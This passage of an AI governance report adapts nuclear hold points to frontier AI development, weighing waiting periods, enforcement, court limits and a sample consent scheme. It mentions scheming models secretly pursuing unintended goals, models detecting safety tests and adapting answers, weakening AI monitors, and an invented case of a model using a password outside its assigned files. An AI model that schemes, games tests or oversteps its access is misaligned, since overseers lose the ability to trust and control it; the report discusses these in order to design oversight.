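|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release, MONITOR Act | Bill | The government | Evaluation of the model |
| Emergency order, FRONTIER Act (July version) | Bill | The Secretary of Commerce or a court, or it expires after 45 or 90 days | The developer has met the order's conditions, or the risk has passed |
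| Court order, Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft | A federal court | Whether Commerce has proved an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal | Nobody; it ends by itself unless an agency extends it | None |
| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic's promise | Nobody; it ends by itself | None |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | In progress | Anthropic | Its own view of its security and alignment |

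The pretraining delay most resembles a hold point in one respect, because Anthropic says it set a higher standard and postponed the work to meet it. But Anthropic chose the standard and will decide whether it has met it. The embedded evaluators may be able to tell the public if the company breaks its promises, but neither they nor anyone else outside the company has to agree before pretraining starts.

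The waiting periods require no evidence, which makes them quick to apply and hard to dispute. But a model with alarming test results could be used to develop its successor from day 15, or day 91, unless someone used a different power to prevent it.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing a leading company of helping to write rules that would protect its lead.

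A good argument for this view is that Anthropic can afford auditors, resident evaluators and staff to write risk assessments, while a new competitor might not be able to. Smith warned in 2024 that excessive licensing burdens could keep a few powerful companies dominant. He also noted that the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning, so a new regulator would probably have to learn much of its job from the companies it regulated.

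Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence of the essay's effect, because the shares had already risen by more than that since falling below their issue price the week before.

Lawmakers can address part of the objection by exempting smaller companies. The July FRONTIER Act would require independent verifiers only at developers with more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A waiting period also does little to help the market leader, which could not use its best model for research while rivals caught up.

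The accusation fits Anthropic's October draft better. That draft would have overridden state laws and weakened the power to block models, and both changes would have helped Anthropic directly.

### Whether anyone could enforce the stops

An ONR inspector can see whether a licensee has poured a foundation, but a regulator would find it much harder to see how an AI company's researchers had used a model. The waiting period depends on distinguishing research "aimed at improving" future models from everything else. Amodei himself describes self-improvement as a spectrum, so that line will be hard to draw. For instance, a company could let a new model fix its data-processing software and call this routine engineering.

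Even for simpler duties, definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology cited a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

A national stop also has limited reach. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people anywhere can copy and modify them, so no regulator can effectively recall them. According to Amodei, US companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A longer American stop could give up that lead without preventing anyone else from building the same system.

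These objections are strong against a rule that relies on companies' own reports, but weaker against stops at the data centre or the start of a large training run, because frontier training needs thousands of chips in places an inspector can visit. Embedded evaluators could also watch how a company uses a model internally, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Neither method would control a foreign developer, so the argument about China still applies unless other countries agree to similar limits.

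### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts are suspicious of "prior restraint", which means forbidding speech until an official approves it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system. It said that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before then must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly.

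Software can count as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court held that requiring a government license to export encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is similar to publishing encryption code, and that a law like the MONITOR Act requires developers to get permission before they publish.

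The government could plausibly answer that people use a model mostly to do things, so approving one may be more like approving a medicine than a film. Training a model or using it inside a company also looks less like speech than publishing it does. The courts have not settled how these principles apply to frontier models, so sponsors of any approval scheme have to expect a legal challenge.

This gives some support to the feature of Anthropic's draft that safety advocates disliked most. A law that makes the government prove its case in court before blocking a model would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than one that makes every developer wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, since the Secretary could act first but would have to justify the order soon afterwards. However, a law that is more likely to survive a challenge might stop fewer dangerous models.

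### Whether the plan is too weak

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, objected that Amodei's plan would gain very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supported the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He also agreed that the government should be able to block models, but expected bitter arguments about individual cases because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

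His group estimated how much the waits would delay two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days throughout the period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

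These are the middle values of wide ranges. The group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this figure was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look as far ahead as superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each wait has a modest effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The losses add up over successive models, so the total delay is longer than a single wait.

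Four months falls short of the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. He compared the waiting period to "a control rod", but control rods can shut a reactor down, whereas this wait only slows development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher, comparing the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He assumed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

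Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He would rather cap the computing power companies devote to AI research than block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safety measures. With a cap, a regulator would not have to judge whether a particular model was safe, which nobody can yet do with much confidence.

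The estimates are good evidence that a 60-day wait would not be enough by itself. They are weaker evidence about the whole plan, because an agency could extend the wait and the government could block a model outright. Those two powers could produce a much longer delay than estimated, but only if officials were willing to use them against companies that were losing money every day.

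## What regulator-controlled stop points for AI would require

A nuclear-style stop for an AI company would end only when a regulator accepted the evidence, whereas a legal waiting period ends on a set date, whatever the tests have shown by then. The law would have to name the stages that need consent, and the regulator would have to know what to ask for at each one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes approval at two of these stages, before large training runs and before release, but no separate stop before a company uses a new model for its own work.

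### A model scheme

The scheme in this table adapts five conditions of the nuclear site licence to the life of one AI model. It is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has proposed it in this form.

| Stage | Nuclear model | Trigger | Evidence | Who releases it | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | LC 19 | A plan to use more than 10²⁶ operations, or a smaller run that the regulator specifies | Forecast of dangerous abilities, security of the weights, test plan, grounds for stopping early | Regulator | Tests that need a trained model |
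| Change of training plan | LC 20 | A change that the developer or the regulator classes as major | New forecast, and the effect on security and tests | Regulator; developer for minor changes | Small effects that the next test will measure |
| Staged testing | LC 21 | A move to a less restricted test, such as one with internet access | Results so far, working barriers and monitoring | Regulator for internet access; developer for other tests | The questions that the next test is meant to answer |
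| First internal use | LC 21 | The developer wants the model to do any of its own work | Full test results, limits on access, a trial of the monitoring | Regulator | Safeguards against misuse by customers |
| Release | LC 21 | The developer wants outsiders to use or download the model | Record of internal use, customer safeguards, plan for withdrawal | Regulator | Minor faults; nothing serious if the developer publishes the weights |
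| Later modification | LC 22 | More training, new tools or longer reasoning time, if the change is major | Tests of what has changed | Regulator; developer for minor changes | Minor faults that the developer can reverse |
| Ordered halt | LC 31 | A serious incident or new evidence of danger | The cause and the remedy | Regulator | Nothing connected with the cause |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the one California and New York use to define a frontier model. A developer knows before starting a run whether it will cross the threshold. But the amount of computation only roughly predicts a model's ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that companies had begun to improve models by letting them reason for longer about each answer, which adds nothing to the computation used in pretraining. The scheme therefore lets the regulator specify a smaller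 run, and treats longer reasoning time as a modification.

An AI developer would be tempted to class its changes as minor, just as a nuclear licensee is. Like ONR, the regulator would need a right to call in any change and occasional checks on those classed as minor.

The stops within testing are based on another part of the nuclear licence, LC 27. As set out by ONR, it bars a licensee from operating or even testing a plant unless suitable safety mechanisms are connected and in good working order. For an AI model, these mechanisms would include the barriers between the test computers and the internet, and the software that monitors what the model does.

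Consent could also come with limits. LC 23 requires a nuclear safety case to identify the limits within which an operation is safe, and the licensee must stay within them. An AI regulator could likewise cap the number of copies running at once, or deny the model access to the computers that train its successor.

Publishing a model's weights deserves the strictest treatment because nobody can recall them. The nearest nuclear rule is LC 5, which requires a licensee to get consent before sending most nuclear matter anywhere in the UK except another nuclear site. The requirement applies whether or not ONR has specified anything. The licensee must keep a record of each consignment for 30 years, or for 50 years from the date of any theft or loss. A regulator could require a similar register of every copy of a frontier model's weights.

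### Internal use as a stop point

Lawmakers could easily overlook internal use, because at that stage there are no customers to protect. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which is entirely about internal use, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that built them, possibly with incomplete safeguards. They thought the companies might never release some of these systems.

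One of their main worries was a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company uses such a model for research, the model may help build its successor before anyone notices the problem. By the time the first model is ready for release, the company may have used its code and its judgements about experiments throughout the successor's development. This is the closest AI equivalent of ONR's argument about foreclosing safer options, and the best reason for putting a stop point before internal use.

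Existing laws might already cover internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that some explicitly included internal use in deployment and most could be read that way. But a regulator that had to rely on such a reading would probably face a challenge in court, so a new law should name internal use.

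Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test models for scheming before using them internally, limit which staff can use them, and share the test results with government. They also wanted each company to have an oversight board and a team to enforce its rules. NNB GenCo has similar bodies, a hold point panel and an internal regulator. ONR can still refuse consent after those bodies have agreed, but none of the recommendations gives anyone outside an AI company that power. The scheme above would keep the evidence they call for and also require consent from outside the company.

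A narrower trigger might be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy already has such a threshold, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In early November 2026 Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The disagreement lasted only days, but the company was interpreting its own rule. This trigger also comes late, since a developer can observe the speed-up only after its models have been doing the research for some time. A stop before the new model's first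 task is simpler to apply.

### One model through the scheme

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 100,000 advanced chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the sort of number that frontier developers exceed. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, the chips cost $6 million a day. The prices, dates and events in this example are invented.

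The developer submits its safety case for the training run on day 0 and has the chips ready on day 60. The regulator takes 75 days to review the safety case, so training starts on day 75. Forty days later, the developer copies the half-trained model and tests the copy in a sealed environment. The original keeps training, so the test adds no delay.

The developer planned 100 days of training. The results look promising, and the developer decides to add 20 days of practice on long programming and hacking tasks. This could make the model more dangerous, so it counts as a major change. The developer applies on day 165, ten days before it wants to begin, and the regulator takes 14 days to agree.

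Training ends on day 199. The developer tests the finished model for 14 days without connecting it to the internet, then submits the results. After 21 days, the regulator allows internal use, but limits the developer to 1,000 copies at once and bars the model from the computers that train new models. The regulator postpones its decision on the safeguards against customer misuse until release.

The developer then needs 30 days to prepare the public version. It applies for consent ten days into this work, and the regulator takes 30 days to agree.

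| Stop | Evidence submitted | Developer ready | Consent | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 75 | 15 days |
| Extra training | Day 165 | Day 175 | Day 179 | 4 days |
| First internal use | Day 213 | Day 213 | Day 234 | 21 days |
| Release | Day 244 | Day 264 | Day 274 | 10 days |

On day 290 the monitoring software detects the model using a password it found outside its assigned files. The regulator orders the developer to stop the model's internal research work within a day. Customers can keep using the public version, which never had access to those files. The developer finds the cause, blocks the route and gets consent to restart on day 302. On day 330 the developer lets the model reason for slightly longer about each answer. Its tests show almost no change in dangerous abilities, so it treats this as a minor modification and goes ahead without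 consent.

The four consents delay release by 50 days, from day 224 to day 274. Of those, 19 days fall before or during training. If the chips stand idle on those days, the developer loses $114 million, or 16 per cent of the $720 million it spends on computing for the run. It could probably recover some of this by using the chips for other work. During the delay after training, the developer loses more in research time and sales than in computing.

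The developer could have avoided 29 of the 50 days by applying earlier, as nuclear licensees do, but not the 21 days before internal use, because the most important evidence did not exist until it had finished the model. The regulator could still save time by reading the draft safety case and the results from half-trained copies in advance. But an AI regulator would have to make its most urgent decision soon after the main evidence arrived, whereas ONR did nearly all its work on the nuclear island before NNB GenCo applied.

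### Waits of 14 and 90 days

The same delay formula works for a fixed wait, which runs from the end of training. Testing also takes time, and the developer would do most of it anyway:

added delay = max(0, length of wait − time the developer needs for its own tests)

In the example, the developer needs 14 days, so a 14-day wait adds no delay and a 90-day wait adds 76 days. If the developer also needed the regulator's consent, it could start internal use 35 days after training at the earliest, and the 90-day wait would add 55 days.

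Fourteen days is also a short time to learn much about a model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its best-known evaluation involves about 1,000 separate attempts at tasks. In theory these take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need fixing, and staff have to check whether the model cheated. A regulator with a 14-day limit might receive the results just as the wait ended.

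METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. This makes it possible to compare the wait at a stop point with the speed of AI progress.

In August 2025 METR published a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Mythos Preview had presumably reached about that level. Going from 2 hours 17 minutes to 16 hours takes 2.8 doublings, which over the 275 days between the updates is one doubling roughly every 100 days.

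This is a rough estimate from two models, and the pace may have quickened since. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. The table therefore includes a doubling time of 50 days as well.

| Wait | Share of a 100-day doubling time | Growth in time horizon during the wait | Share of a 50-day doubling time | Growth in time horizon during the wait |
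|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14% | 10% | 28% | 21% |
| 90 days | 90% | 87% | 180% | 248% |

At the slower pace, rivals could use a 90-day wait to almost double the length of task their models can do. A developer that waited alone would fall behind by less than that, because it could keep doing research with its previous model. Still, 90 days is a substantial share of the doubling time, unlike 14 days.

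The table also shows a problem with writing a number of days into law. If progress became twice as fast, a 90-day wait would cover nearly two doublings instead of one. That might be desirable, since faster progress leaves less time to find problems, but it would also make the wait more burdensome than the legislature intended.

A time horizon would be a poor trigger for a stop. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 100 days, that is about 120 days of progress. A law that required consent for any model with a horizon of 40 hours, for example, could therefore apply about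 four months too early or too late.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four groups: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hold points belong in the last group, which Hatz calls relatively new and quite optimistic. Researchers in this group recommend a single regulator with a clear mandate, oversight from development to deployment, and a duty on the developer to show that risks stay below a set level. Hatz's summary of their recommendations does not mention permission at each stage.

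Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology against critics who think the two are too different. She argues that even a loose comparison can supply useful concepts, show what will not work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But she accepts that copying a policy directly requires the technologies to be more similar. A hold point scheme for AI would be very close to a direct copy, so her defence does not cover it, and a proposal for one would have to address each important difference between the two technologies.

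Her sample also favours people who find the comparison useful, because she included only works that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI. This left out anyone who had briefly considered the comparison and rejected it.

ONR can set most of its construction stops years before any radiological hazard appears. An AI model may become dangerous during training or testing, and nobody knows in advance when. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute said it had paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

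The incident supports an early stop more than it weakens the comparison with nuclear regulation. A nuclear licensee also faces new hazards during tests, and LC 21 lets ONR require consent before the licensee moves from one stage of commissioning to the next. The institute's pause worked much like a hold point, with conditions set in advance, but the institute itself decided when it had met them. A regulator that ran dangerous tests of its own would need another body to approve them.

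**Where one stage ends.** A regulator can set boundaries between stages of AI development using things it can count or see, such as the number of computing operations completed, or whether the model has an internet connection or an account on the company's systems. Training changes billions of numbers a little at a time, so the point where a harmless model becomes dangerous isn't visible in the way that poured concrete is on a building site. The stages of nuclear construction are also partly chosen, since the licensee decides where each one ends.

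Copying is a harder problem. A model, unlike a reactor, can be stolen on a disk, and shutting down one copy does not stop others running elsewhere. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Strong security has to be in place before training starts, because a halt would come too late for a stolen model. But copying also makes testing easier. A developer can test one copy while holding back the original and, unlike a reactor builder, can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

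Nuclear commissioning tests check plant against its "design assumptions". Engineers decide how much water a pump should move, then measure whether it does. AI developers instead train a model and then find out what it can do, so a test can reveal a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for.

Safety criteria could be written down before training, just as NNB GenCo wrote its criteria before its panel judged the reactor vessel. This would make it harder to change the criteria later to justify a decision, but the list of dangers could still be incomplete.

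**Experience elsewhere.** Hinkley Point C has sister plants to learn from, while a new frontier model has only its predecessors, smaller versions and half-trained copies, which can show a trend. Developers can also forecast a model's general performance fairly well from the data and computing power that go into it. But Caputo notes that models sometimes show unexpected abilities, and a consent would need to allow for them. One sensible approach is to start with few copies and narrow access, then relax the limits in steps, as reactor operators do when raising power.

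A regulator would need to know whether a model's test results reflect how it behaves in use. Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers its testers want.

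The most serious difference is that an AI model may recognise when it is being tested. The calculation of how many tests Sizewell B's protection software would need assumed that the tests were like real use. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, running thousands more will not show how it behaves in real use.

More realistic tests would reduce the problem. So would evidence from real use, because a model that behaves well only in tests should sometimes visibly misbehave once it is deployed. Developers already use AI systems to monitor the actions and written reasoning of other AI systems. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported signs that several of the properties that let these monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

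A regulator should therefore put more weight on limits that would hold even if the model misbehaved. A model with no route to the training computers cannot tamper with its successor, however it would have behaved in a test. Similarly, nuclear plants are designed to allow for the failure of most of their equipment. NNB GenCo does argue that its reactor vessel will never fail, but nobody in 2026 could honestly argue that about a frontier model.

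### Staff, access and legal force

Belfield thought that international oversight could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that only a few could carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each. If five to ten companies each carried out one or two runs a year, there would be 5 to 20 runs a year. With four consents for each run, an AI regulator would make 20 to 80 decisions a year. If each decision took five specialists six weeks, and each specialist worked 45 weeks a year, the regulator would need about 13 to 53 specialists.

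Any government that takes the subject seriously could afford that, although AI companies would also want to hire the specialists. But the estimate is probably low, because companies now update their models more often. METR added measurements for four OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026. Some of these were probably made by training an earlier model further rather than starting from scratch. The scheme would treat those as modifications, and the regulator would soon have a backlog unless it had a way to sort minor changes from major ones.

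Access may be harder to get than staff. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company let METR see a good deal of confidential material but had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is fair in itself, was that the details could help other developers go faster.

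A regulator could keep such details secret and still act on them. METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas under LC 14 ONR can require a licensee to hand over any safety case document it specifies. Under LC 29, ONR can also require tests that the licensee had not planned, after consulting the licensee, which must then send it the results. An AI regulator would need both powers. The power to require tests would be especially useful if a developer avoided tests that might produce unwelcome results.

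More access would not resolve every uncertainty. METR found that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. A regulator could at least put the burden of proof on the developer, as ONR does when it refuses to release a hold point until the licensee has made its case.

Finally, the regulator needs a way to detect and punish a developer that starts without permission. A large training run is hard to hide completely. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply of AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the controlled goods for nuclear programmes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Governments could make access to advanced chips depend on obeying the rules. Usage reports from data centres could then reveal an undeclared run.

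The chips could even enforce the stop. O'Gara and colleagues describe "offline licensing", under which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. A developer without consent could not train on its chips, even if it owned 100,000 of them. The technology is not ready. It would have to resist tampering by skilled attackers, possibly including governments, and protect lawful users' privacy. It would also do little to stop a developer from using a model internally, which can take far fewer chips than training and looks much like ordinary business. For that stage, the regulator would depend on inspectors inside the company, records of what the model had done, and staff willing to report a breach.

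### Fixed or discretionary stops

ONR chooses most of the stop points in construction and commissioning, whereas French law fixes the one before fuel loading. An AI law could fix the stop points itself or let the regulator choose them.

Discretion works well for ONR because the regulator has time to exercise it. ONR issued its first specifications for Hinkley Point C almost four years after it granted the licence, and still had five months before the concrete was due. The imaginary training run in the example lasts 124 days, including the pause. A regulator that had to notice the run, decide that it mattered and issue a specification might not act until the developer had finished.

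A new regulator would also lack ONR's standing. Its officials would have to impose each stop on companies with more money, more expertise and better political connections than the agency. If the law imposed the stops, officials would not have to argue for each one. A fixed rule would also be fairer, because each company could be sure that its rivals faced the same stop.

Fixed rules date quickly. Caputo found that the EU AI Act's wording about "models" already fitted poorly in early 2025, when the risks were moving towards systems and agents built around models. A list of required tests, or a precise number of operations, could become useless within a year or two.

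A mixture of mandatory and discretionary stops would suit AI better than either kind alone. The law could require consent by default at two stages, the start of a large training run and the first internal use, and let the regulator waive it in writing for a model that clearly added little risk. Every other stop could be at the regulator's discretion, as most are at Hinkley Point C. The statute would impose the duty to wait, and the regulator would choose the tests and adjust the thresholds. The two default stops would apply unless the regulator waived them and published its reasons, whereas ONR has to act to create a stop.

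The law would also have to cover cases where the regulator does not respond. LC 19(4) sets no deadline, but American courts would probably not accept an open-ended wait for permission to publish a model. Automatic release after a deadline would be worse for safety. A better rule would give the regulator a fixed period, allow one extension with written reasons, and then let the developer ask a court to order a decision. The model would stay at the stop point until the regulator or the court decided.
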